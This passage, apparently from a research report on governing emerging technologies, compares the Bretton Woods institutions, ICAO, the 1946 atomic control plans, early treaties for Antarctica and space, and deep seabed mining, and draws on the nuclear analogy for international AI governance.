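The IMF's first big loan broke one of its main rules, the one against lending to cover an outflow of capital. In 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. Britain was earning more abroad than it spent, but investors sold pounds, and the Bank of England used up its dollars defending the exchange rate of $2.80. The United States withheld its support until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops. It then backed an IMF package of $1.3 billion, of which Britain drew $561 million at once. The IMF's former historian Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, notes that IMF staff openly described the loan as covering a capital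 outflow. The directors approved it, with only Egypt abstaining.

Traders can move capital by changing when they pay, which undermined the founders' assumption that governments could free payments for trade while controlling movements of capital. An importer who expects the pound to fall pays foreign suppliers early, and an exporter delays turning dollars into pounds. Keynes had recognised in 1942 that effective controls would probably require checks on all foreign transactions, and would work better if countries at both ends cooperated. White's early drafts would have required this cooperation by making members refuse deposits from another member's residents unless that member's government gave permission. Helleiner (2015), in *International Policy Coordination for Development*, shows that New York bankers opposed this requirement and that the final text merely allowed countries to help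 one another. The planners had therefore foreseen the problem and proposed a remedy, but gave it up for political reasons.

Mobile capital also made it harder for governments to adjust their exchange rates, as the system allowed. If a government asked the Fund for permission to devalue and the news leaked, investors would sell its currency before the change. Mikesell thinks this probably discouraged some governments from devaluing when they should have. The dollar was even harder to devalue, because other currencies were pegged to it and Congress would have had to approve a new official price for gold. In 1944 a dollar devaluation had seemed inconceivable. When American deficits grew in the late 1960s, there was no workable way to carry one out, and in 1971 the United States cut the dollar's link to gold, ending the system of fixed exchange rates.

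The Fund survived because it found other work. In the 1970s it lent to countries struggling with higher oil prices. During the debt crisis of 1982, which hit Latin America hardest, it organised rescues and made commercial banks contribute to them. *From Suez to Tequila* (Boughton, 1997) calls this the defining moment in the Fund's development as a crisis manager. The founders had hoped that the promise of credit would prevent crises, but the Fund now mostly helps countries after one has begun. It has not always had enough money for this. When investors fled Mexico in 1994 and 1995, the US government had to provide $20 billion from a fund of its own. The Fund took on more monitoring of the financial system after the Asian crisis of 1997 and again after 2008.

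The Fund's Articles made these changes easier. They allowed the Fund to waive its lending limits and left vague how strict its conditions should be. Members could also enlarge the quotas, and with them the Fund's resources, by a four-fifths vote, without amending the treaty. Mikesell adds that the larger contributions cost governments nothing in their budgets, because governments received a claim on the Fund in return. But no country's quota could change without its consent, and voting power depends mainly on quotas, so the distribution of votes has been much harder to reform than the Fund's work.

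### The trade organisation that never opened

The planners also wanted an International Trade Organization, to prevent a return to the tariff wars of the 1930s. Governments negotiated its charter at Geneva in 1947 and Havana in 1948. Poorer countries had a majority at Havana and used it to win much of what they had failed to get at Bretton Woods, including preferential tariffs, the right to protect new industries, and agreements to steady raw material prices. Each country would have had one vote in the organization.

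The charter met opposition in the US Congress and the British Parliament, and in December 1950 President Truman decided not to submit it to Congress. Most other industrial countries had made their approval depend on America's, so the organisation never opened. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a narrower text on lowering tariffs step by step, survived.

The IMF was ambitious too, so the lesson is not simply to avoid ambitious blueprints. Frieden observes that nobody had tried to design the structure of the world economy before. But White had cut the plan down before Congress saw it. The April 1942 draft would have given the Fund a say over tariffs, export subsidies and domestic monetary policy, and those powers were gone by 1944. The Senate approved the Bretton Woods agreements in July 1945, while the administration could still present them as part of the peace. The trade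 charter became more demanding as negotiations continued, and by the time it reached Washington, the administration could no longer present it that way.

GATT survived because it could work without the larger plan. This suited countries that mainly wanted lower tariffs, but the poorer countries lost almost everything they had gained at Havana. The later move to a stronger institution, the World Trade Organization, did not remove the dependence on one powerful member. Its appeal body stopped functioning in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

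### Plans for poorer countries

Helleiner offers the best evidence that the economic planners were doing more than correcting old mistakes. Helleiner shows that development was in White's first drafts for the World Bank, though historians have usually described it as an afterthought to rebuilding Europe. Helleiner also shows that no earlier international financial institution had been created to make long-term development loans to poorer countries. More than half of the governments at Bretton Woods came from poorer regions, and they won a clause requiring the Bank to treat development as fairly as reconstruction.

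White's drafts went further and proposed settling international debts by compulsory arbitration and stabilising the prices of raw materials. Officials dropped these proposals because they doubted Congress would accept them. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, people closer to the New York banks took charge of American policy and had little interest in what remained. Some of the ideas returned in the 1960s, when the World Bank began lending on easy terms and the IMF offered extra help to countries whose export earnings had suddenly dropped.

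Mikesell, who was there, remembers a cautious charter and thinks the Bank took more than twenty years to become a development institution. Both accounts can be right, because Helleiner mainly describes what the planners wanted, while Mikesell describes what the charter led the Bank to do. The planners' foresight had limits. They took many of their methods from recent American lending to Latin America, and according to Frieden they did not expect most colonies to become independent for a long time. They prepared for poor countries to industrialise, but not for dozens of new states that would want a say in the rules.

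### Rules for an industry that barely existed

Air travel is a clearer case of planning ahead. Delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago in late 1944, when few people had ever flown abroad as passengers. In a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz write that the delegates expected civil aviation to be essential to the post-war economy. The Chicago Convention, which they signed that December, now has 193 members.

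Its main text covers matters that were unlikely to change much. Each state controls its own airspace, each aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it, and aircraft and crews need licences. The technical rules are in annexes, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can revise without reopening the treaty:

1. The Assembly, in which every member has a seat, sets the policy aims.
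2. Panels of experts, who do not represent their governments, draft a standard.
3. The Council, which now has 36 member states, adopts it by a two-thirds vote.
4. Under Article 90 of the Convention, the standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object.
5. Under Article 38, a country that cannot comply must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ.

Because governments that do not object are counted as consenting, a few reluctant ones cannot delay the rest. ICAO has used the annexes to set standards for collision warnings, flight recorders, aircraft noise and the transport of lithium batteries, which the delegates at Chicago did not have to foresee.

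ICAO cannot punish anyone, so governments enforce its standards on one another. They have a strong reason to, because every country wants safe aircraft in its skies and permission for its own aircraft to land abroad. Heffernan and Schwartz find the organisation much weaker where countries' interests conflict. Countries still mostly bargain in pairs over which airlines may fly which scheduled routes, and the results are often protectionist. The European Union lost patience over carbon emissions and extended its own scheme to foreign airlines. ICAO then agreed a compromise, but China and Russia refused to join its voluntary first phase.

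### What the surviving designs had in common

Plans that looked ahead did not reliably produce better institutions than plans that looked back. The planners' concern about hot money came from the 1930s, and it was justified, because speculation later helped destroy the system of fixed exchange rates. The plans for development looked to the future but lost most of their American support soon after the conference.

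How much a design depended on the world staying as it was in 1944 mattered more. The fixed exchange rates required a strong dollar and effective controls on capital, and they worked as intended for about ten years. ICAO's annexes and the IMF's lending powers allowed new decisions, so they could outlast mistaken forecasts. GATT likewise let governments lower tariffs gradually instead of settling them all at the start. Flexible procedures could not have saved the trade organisation, though, because Congress never approved it.

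The IMF's survival is also weaker evidence of good design than it seems. As Pierson warned, an institution's present usefulness may owe little to its founders, and the Fund no longer runs the monetary system it was created to run. ICAO's survival is better evidence because it still does the main job its founders gave it, but that job was easier. Every country gains from common safety standards, whereas a rule on exchange rates determines whether debtors or creditors bear the burden of adjustment.

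## Will states bind themselves before the harm? Atomic energy, Antarctica and space

Britain and the United States argued over the monetary rules of 1944 partly because each could foresee whether it would borrow or lend. If neither had known, both might have preferred a rule that was fair to borrowers and lenders. Some economists and political scientists therefore expect states to agree more readily on rules for a new technology while nobody can tell who will gain from it. If they are right, states have a reason to negotiate early apart from the danger of acting too late.

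### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed this idea in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), a book about how people choose constitutions. Voters know roughly what this year's tax bill will cost them, but when they choose a tax rule for the next fifty years, they cannot know whether they will be rich or poor while it applies. They therefore have a selfish reason to want a rule they could live with in either case. Brennan and Buchanan called this condition a veil of uncertainty. The philosopher John Rawls had earlier asked readers to imagine people who did not know their place in society, but Brennan and Buchanan meant uncertainty that people really face. This uncertainty grows the longer a rule will last and the more situations it covers.

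Oran Young (1989) applied the idea to treaties in *The Politics of International Regime Formation*. He thought agreement took more than the veil, and also looked for effective leadership, clear ways to check compliance, and an outside shock or crisis. In his account, then, uncertainty and crisis can help the same negotiation.

A small example shows how the veil works. Two rivals are developing a technology. Without rules, the one that ends up ahead gains 10 and the other loses 14. With rules, both get 0. If each thinks it has an even chance of leading, then without rules it expects

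½ × 10 − ½ × 14 = −2

and it signs. Once everyone can see who leads, the leader would give up 10 by signing, so it refuses unless somebody pays it more than 10. The laggard would pay up to 14 to avoid its loss, which leaves room for a bargain on paper. But the laggard would have to find the money after losing the race, and the leader would have to trust it to pay.

Even before the race is over, a deal depends on how each side rates its own chances. A state that puts its chance of leading at p expects 10p − 14(1 − p) without rules. This is above zero when p is greater than 14/24, or about 58 per cent, and a state that confident refuses rules unless it is compensated. Two rivals who each believe they have a 60 per cent chance will never sign, although they can't both be right. If they agree that the odds are 60 to 40, a small payment is enough to secure a deal. Without rules, the favourite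 expects to gain only 0.4 and the underdog expects to lose 4.4, so a payment of 1 from the underdog would leave both better off.

Agreement is easier when the state that falls behind loses more. If that loss were 100 instead of 14, a state would refuse to agree only if it were more than about 91 per cent sure of leading.

After signing, the state that turns out to lead can still gain 10 by leaving, so the treaty lasts only if that state would lose more than 10 in other ways. James Fearon (1998) also argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the longer an agreement will last, the more reason each government has to hold out for good terms. Permanence may therefore make negotiators fairer, as Brennan and Buchanan expected, or more stubborn. The effect presumably depends largely on how well they think they can guess their future position.

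Economists have studied the timing of agreements with formal models of pollution treaties. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (1998), Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin modelled three countries that do not yet know which of them will benefit most from cleaner air. The countries expect to do better by negotiating before they learn this. In *Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (2008), Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph compared countries that learn how much damage pollution does before deciding whether to join a treaty, after joining but before setting their emissions, or too late for either decision. The chance to learn generally lowered the total benefit a treaty could achieve. Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo later found that payments between countries could offset much of this kind of loss.

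These models support early negotiation, but they assume that all countries estimate the same odds, which rivals in a technological race often don't. Pollution treaties also differ from such a race because there is no reward for finishing first.

### The atomic plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States offered, on certain conditions, to give up the only atomic bombs in the world. Others had suggested international control before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks, but neither took his advice (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

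The first detailed plan was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). A board of five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it in about seven weeks. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that oversaw the board, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board.

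The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries would promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. Their reasoning ran as follows:

1. Fuel for a power station and fuel for a bomb go through most of the same steps.
2. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every mine and plant and judge what its government intended.
3. If an international authority did all the dangerous work itself, no government would have a lawful reason to do any.
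4. A uranium mine or separation plant in national hands would then be a violation whatever its purpose, and much easier to recognise.

Barnard and colleagues explained that under this scheme "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and production plants. It would spread the plants among countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. It would also be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives, because it would need to know more than anyone else to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work.

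Governments and companies could still do research and run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be unfit for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible. So some of the best-informed people in the world built a false assumption into their design. Because the Authority could redraw the line, it might have corrected the mistake if it had discovered it before somebody exploited it.

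The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, also had to persuade Americans to give up an advantage. They argued that it would not last, and expected the position to have "changed profoundly" within five to twenty years. They also argued that the United States would be especially exposed in a world where many countries had bombs, because it was reluctant to strike first. They were trying to put the United States, which knew it was ahead, behind a veil of uncertainty by making Americans think about a time when it might not be.

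How persuasive that was depended on how long the lead would last. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, reports that two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought twenty years was more likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Anyone who believed Groves in 1946 would have seen much less reason to bargain than there was, like the overconfident rivals in the example.

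### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their scheme considerably. Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet response five days after Baruch presented the plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
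|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | An international authority owns the materials and runs the plants | The authority controls dangerous plants, with more room for private mining and refining | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | It stops making them and disposes of its stock once controls and penalties are working | All countries destroy their bombs within three months of a ban taking effect |
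| Violations | A violation gives other countries early warning, so that they can respond | Swift and certain punishment | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | No proposal to change it | No veto to protect a violator | The veto stays |

In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch defended the change on the veto. He told the Commission that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." But Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been war, and no voting rule could make that easy.

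The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium supplies, which would have opened Soviet territory to outsiders while the Americans kept their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped partway through and lost little. Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs before anyone had built a system to check on other countries. Wu notes that Soviet statements on international control were deliberately vague.

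In October 1946 the Commission's scientific committee said it had found no scientific reason to think effective control was impossible, although the Soviet member called its conclusions hypothetical because the information was limited. The two governments moved closer on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, shows that Stalin approved a proposal in November for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By the end of December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto on punishment and still wanted the ban on bombs to come first.

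### How the plan failed

Accounts of the final vote differ. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, where an abstention by the Soviet Union and Poland amounted to a veto. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, by a reporter who covered the vote (Kihss, 1946), shows that it took place in the Atomic Energy Commission on the afternoon of 30 December. Ten members voted for a report based on Baruch's principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Department of Energy's *International Control* dates the vote to 31 December, the day the Commission was due to send the report to the Security Council.

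An earlier vote, on 20 December 1946, adds to the confusion. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reports that it approved the American plan in principle by 10 to 0. Poland was the only country counted as abstaining, because the Soviet delegate, Gromyko, had refused to take part.

Baruch therefore won both votes, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. According to Wu, the Security Council sent the report back to the Commission in March 1947, and the Soviet Union cast its formal veto only in the summer of 1948, against a resolution to approve the Commission's reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but its resolution was not binding, and the talks stopped in November 1949.

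Better terms might not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the programme, according to the Wilson Center. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, but caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

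The plan was early in a limited sense. It came after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and its drafters wrote of an "already launched" atomic arms race. But only one country had the bomb, and it had very few. Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The plan preceded the large stockpiles, the hydrogen bomb and any war between two nuclear powers. On the theory of the veil, however, the deadline that matters is the point at which people learn who is ahead, and the plan missed it. Bohr's proposal of 1944 came closer to meeting that deadline, though American officials already knew that they had the largest project.

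### Five agreements made early

States did later agree on rules for places and weapons that they had barely begun to use. Three of these agreements have mostly held, and two had little effect.

| Agreement | What nobody knew | Who gave up what | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Whether the continent had valuable minerals or much military use | Seven countries stopped pressing their claims to territory; all members gave up military bases and nuclear tests there | Yes |
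| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Who would reach the Moon first, and what weapons in orbit could do | The United States and the Soviet Union gave up territorial claims in space and nuclear weapons in orbit | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Whether and when mining the Moon would pay | Members gave up exclusive rights to its resources | In force since 1984, but without the United States, Russia or China |
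| Antarctic minerals convention, 1988 | Whether there were deposits worth mining | Members would have needed international approval to mine | It never entered into force |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | How useful such weapons would be in battle | Members gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently | No confirmed use of a banned weapon in war |

Argentina, Britain and Chile claimed overlapping territory in Antarctica, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. The Antarctic Treaty left these claims unsettled. Article IV provides that nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim, so each government could tell its voters that it had given up nothing. The negotiators also left out mining, which would have forced them to decide who owned the land.

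States accept inspection much more readily in places where they do not yet have secrets. The Antarctic Treaty allows any of its leading members to inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union had resisted Baruch's survey of its uranium, but it accepted this without great difficulty because it had little to hide in Antarctica and inspectors there would learn nothing about its factories.

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before Americans landed on the Moon. Both superpowers could plausibly hope to get there first, so a ban on claiming territory protected each if the other succeeded. This is probably the closest real case to the even odds in the example. The United States landed first and claimed no territory.

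The treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit required less of the two countries. Each already had ground-based missiles that could reach the other, and a bomb in orbit would have been expensive and hard to control. They kept the military satellites they valued, including spy satellites. The Soviet Union also developed a missile that would enter orbit but come down before completing a circuit, and American officials accepted that testing it did not break the treaty. No member has the right to inspect another's satellites. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit.

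The protocol on blinding lasers, often cited in debates about banning autonomous weapons, came later in the weapons' development than its reputation suggests. The United States was already developing a portable laser, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising one at arms fairs. The International Committee of the Red Cross and several governments campaigned for a ban, and the American government, which had resisted, changed its position in 1995 and cancelled its weapon. The protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

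### Two that came to little

Members of the Moon Agreement call the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and promise to set up an international system for managing them when mining is about to become feasible. Poorer countries were seeking the same principle for the deep seabed. Nobody was close to mining the Moon in 1979, so a simple reading of the theory implies that states should have agreed easily.

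But everyone could see that the United States and the Soviet Union were the most likely to get there. The United States had landed twelve men on the Moon, and the Soviet Union had brought back soil with robots. Promising to share meant they would have to give something up, even if only in the distant future, and American space enthusiasts lobbied hard against the agreement. The United States later passed a law that lets its companies own what they extract in space. The agreement has never had more than eighteen members, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024.

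The Antarctic minerals convention failed for other reasons. It took six years to negotiate and would have allowed mining only after strict environmental checks. Nobody knew whether Antarctica had valuable deposits or where they might be, so states still could not tell who would gain from mining. Then in early 1989 an Argentine supply ship spilled fuel near an American research station in Antarctica, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Australia and France, which both had territorial claims, decided not to join, and the convention could not enter into force without them.

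In 1991 the same group of states agreed to ban Antarctic mining altogether, and that ban is still in force. No mining had taken place by then, though there had already been an accident. This is evidence against the view that early agreement depends on uncertainty alone. The states knew no more about the minerals in 1991 than in 1988, but public opinion had changed, and a flat ban was easier to defend than a system of permits.

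### Weapons that states banned before using them

Discussions of early arms control usually cite a few favourite cases instead of counting systematically. The list changes considerably if it starts with the Hague conference of 1899, where states banned shells that spread poison gas and, for five years, bombs dropped from balloons. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, treats these bans as early attempts to regulate how armies use a technology in wartime.

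| Weapon | Year of the ban | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped from balloons | 1899 | The ban lapsed, and several major powers refused to renew it; Italy bombed Libya from the air in 1911 |
| Shells that spread poison gas | 1899 | Armies used gas on a large scale from 1915 |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | 1967 | No known deployment |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 1971 | No known deployment |
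| Blinding lasers | 1995 | No confirmed use in war |

The success rate of three in five means very little. The table leaves out every proposal that never became a treaty, such as Baruch's, and those failures matter most to someone deciding whether to try. It also doesn't show whether states held back because of a treaty or because they had little interest in what it banned. Submarines already hide nuclear weapons at sea better than a fixed installation on the seabed would, so states might have left the seabed alone without a treaty. The two bans that failed faced a world war or the years leading up to one, while the others have not yet faced a war between great powers.

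Trager thinks that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He thinks the later treaties against chemical and biological weapons were easier to reach because some powerful countries believed they had better weapons. The biological weapons treaty does not provide for monitoring, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Trager still thinks such treaties are useful, because scientists can no longer work openly on the weapons and few states will admit to having them.

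### Is early agreement only for things that hardly matter?

The three agreements that held support Trager's view to a point. None took away a weapon or territory that a great power relied on. Russia and the United States lost little by leaving the seabed and Antarctica unarmed, so one could reasonably conclude that states will bind themselves early when they have to give up almost nothing.

Low stakes were not enough to win support for the Moon Agreement. The leading space powers refused to join even though the Moon's minerals were worth nothing to anyone in 1979. The stakes were also not obviously low when the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967. The two superpowers were spending enormous sums on reaching the Moon, and each had every reason to fear that the other would plant its flag there. They seem to have agreed because neither could be sure of winning the race.

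The agreements also differ in what they required of governments. The Antarctic, space and laser treaties mostly banned things states had not started doing. The plans of 1946, the Moon Agreement and the minerals convention needed a new authority, a system of permits or a way to share the proceeds, all of which raise the question of who will be in charge. A ban that applies to everyone leaves less to argue about, which might explain why the ban on Antarctic mining succeeded two years after the plan to manage mining there had failed.

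The six cases suggest that early agreement is most likely when it is unclear who will win and the rule is a simple prohibition. If the leader is obvious and the plan calls for a powerful new organisation, as in 1946, the leader will want guarantees that its rivals find threatening. Six cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since the more ambitious plans also tended to involve more valuable things.

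### The nuclear analogy for AI

Researchers on AI governance draw on the 1946 debate over atomic energy more often than on Antarctica or the Moon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Some revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of putting dangerous work under international control. Others compare advanced chips to uranium, since both are physical inputs that a government might track or withhold. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that a few countries, most of them American allies, dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

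The consultants' best idea applies fairly well to AI. Inspectors cannot easily tell from outside whether a large computing cluster is training a medical model or a weapon. If every very large training run had to take place in a registered facility, they would only need to find the unregistered ones, not guess at anyone's intentions. It is difficult to define which runs should count, because the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas the physical definition of bomb fuel does not change from year to year.

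Critics think AI differs too much from nuclear technology for governments to copy nuclear institutions directly. Zaidi and Dafoe, who recommend studying the case, list many of the differences themselves. Governments owned nuclear technology in the 1940s, whereas private companies lead in AI and already sell it around the world. Nuclear tests and missiles are easier for outsiders to detect than AI. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, while some of the dangers of AI are still theoretical. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) concludes that a nuclear-style system would suit AI if it posed serious and widespread risks, needed substantial resources and relied on physical assets that could be monitored. AI that was dangerous but cheap would need rules closer to those for genetic engineering.

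*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think Moscow saw the failed Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that an AI agreement which locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. An American offer to freeze AI at its present level would be open to that objection. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describes 1946 as a missed opportunity that delayed effective nuclear governance for decades. That probably overstates the opportunity, if Stalin was never going to give up his bomb. Maas also recognises the opposite mistake of acting too early, and recalls lawyers who debated a treaty for the centre of the Earth in the 1950s and worldwide rules for controlling the weather in the following decades.

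One difference that Zaidi and Dafoe identify between nuclear weapons and AI affects the veil of uncertainty. Once a country can strike back after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If the leader in the earlier example gained 50 instead of 10, and the laggard still lost 14, a state would refuse to sign whenever it thought its chance of leading was above 22 per cent. Two rivals with even odds would therefore both prefer to race.

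Fear of a shared disaster, by contrast, can make even a state that is sure of its lead want rules. Suppose that a race might end in a catastrophe in which each side would lose 100, whoever was ahead. A state certain to lead, and to gain 10 if all went well, would want rules if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 9 per cent. If leading were worth 50, the threshold would be about 33 per cent. The leaders in AI might therefore agree to rules early even if they were sure of their lead, but they would have to believe in a danger that nobody has yet seen. In 1946 everyone had seen what atomic bombs could do, and the American and Soviet governments still couldn't agree on who should disarm or open up to inspection first.

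## Can designers foresee enough? The deep seabed and the EU AI Act

States that agree to act early still have to write rules for a technology they have not seen. Two of the most detailed attempts are the UN's rules for mining the deep seabed and the European Union's law on AI. Both rested on forecasts of what a technology would look like, and governments had to change both before their main provisions took effect.

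### A treaty for a mining boom

Potato-sized nodules on the ocean floor, four to six kilometres down, contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that the nodules in the Pacific held enough copper for 6,000 years and enough nickel for 150,000, at the rate the world used them in 1960. He wanted the seabed beyond national waters to become the common heritage of mankind. He estimated that an international agency could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975, including income from offshore oil.

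For about ten years events seemed to support the forecast. Mining companies from the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan formed consortia, and in 1978 one of them raised about 800 tonnes of nodules from the Pacific. But a CIA cover story also made commercial mining look closer than it was. The public believed that Howard Hughes had built the *Glomar Explorer* to mine nodules, when the ship belonged to a CIA operation that lifted part of a sunken Soviet submarine in 1974.

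Governments negotiated the Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982. Part XI created an International Seabed Authority, and each of its main mechanisms was based on a forecast.

| Mechanism | How it would have worked | What the negotiators expected |
|---|---|---|
| Paired sites | A company applying to mine had to find an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority kept half for its own company or for poorer countries | Companies would want sites badly enough to give half away |
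| The Enterprise | The Authority would run its own mining company, and member governments would lend or guarantee the money for its first mine | Mining would pay well enough to repay the loans and leave a profit to share |
| Technology transfer | Companies had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market | A few firms would control the technology |
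| Production ceiling | The Authority would limit the nickel that seabed mines could produce, for up to 25 years | Seabed mines would produce enough to hurt countries that mined on land |

Canada, then a leading nickel producer, wanted the ceiling, as did several copper and cobalt exporters. The negotiators tied it to future demand for nickel. Seabed mines could together supply all the growth in demand from the five years before mining began, and 60 per cent of the growth after that:

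ceiling = (N₀ − N₋₅) + 0.6 × (Nₜ − N₀)

N₀ is world demand just before mining starts, N₋₅ is demand five years earlier, and Nₜ is demand in the year in question. Suppose demand starts at 600,000 tonnes and grows by 4 per cent a year. It reaches 730,000 tonnes after five years, when mining starts, and about 1,080,000 ten years later, so the ceiling is 130,000 plus 60 per cent of 350,000, or about 340,000 tonnes. That is enough for about nine mines producing 38,000 tonnes each, the amount the treaty set aside for the Enterprise's first production. If demand grew by only 1 per cent a year, a further clause would limit the total to about 97,000 tonnes, or two and a half mines.

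The boom never came because metal prices fell in the 1980s, mining at such depths remained expensive, and companies found plenty of nickel on land. The negotiators' forecast of demand was quite good in the long run, but they were wrong about where the nickel would come from. On US Geological Survey figures, world nickel output grew nearly fivefold between 1980 and 2024, or about 3.5 per cent a year. All of it came from land, and Indonesia alone now produces more than half.

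### Rewriting the rules before anyone mined

President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982. His administration objected to the production ceiling, the compulsory sale of technology and the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's council. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and most other industrial countries signed but held back from ratifying. By November 1993 sixty countries had ratified, almost all of them poorer ones. That was enough for the treaty to take effect a year later, but without the countries that were expected to fund it.

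In July 1994 the General Assembly therefore adopted a second agreement that overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. The vote was 121 to none, with seven abstentions. The agreement removed the production ceiling and the compulsory technology transfer. The Enterprise could begin mining only through joint ventures, and governments no longer had to finance it. The United States would get a seat on the council if it joined, because the agreement reserved one for the country with the largest economy when the convention came into force. The agreement kept the common heritage principle, the Authority and the paired sites.

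The mistaken forecast did less damage than one might expect because nobody had started mining, so no company or country depended on the old rules. It probably also made the compromise easier, since the poorer countries were giving up income that no longer seemed close. But the forecast was not the only problem. The Reagan administration disliked the 1982 rules on principle, and might have disliked them even more if a mining boom had arrived.

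Commercial mining in international waters still hasn't begun. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments oppose mining until scientists know more about the environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). In 2021, Nauru tried to force a decision by invoking a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the council two years to finish its mining rules. The council missed that deadline, and the Authority's 2026 annual meeting also ended without agreed rules, as dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported.

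The United States never joined, and it is now preparing to license mining on its own under a 1980 domestic law. The applicant furthest ahead is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Two of its subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, also hold exploration contracts from the Authority for areas that the paired-site rule had set aside. The subsidiaries have sued the Authority. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes this as the first contentious case to reach the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal.

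The US ocean agency certified the company's exploration application in 2026, and conservation groups sued in September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes separate exploration leases in US federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

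### A law for AI systems with a purpose

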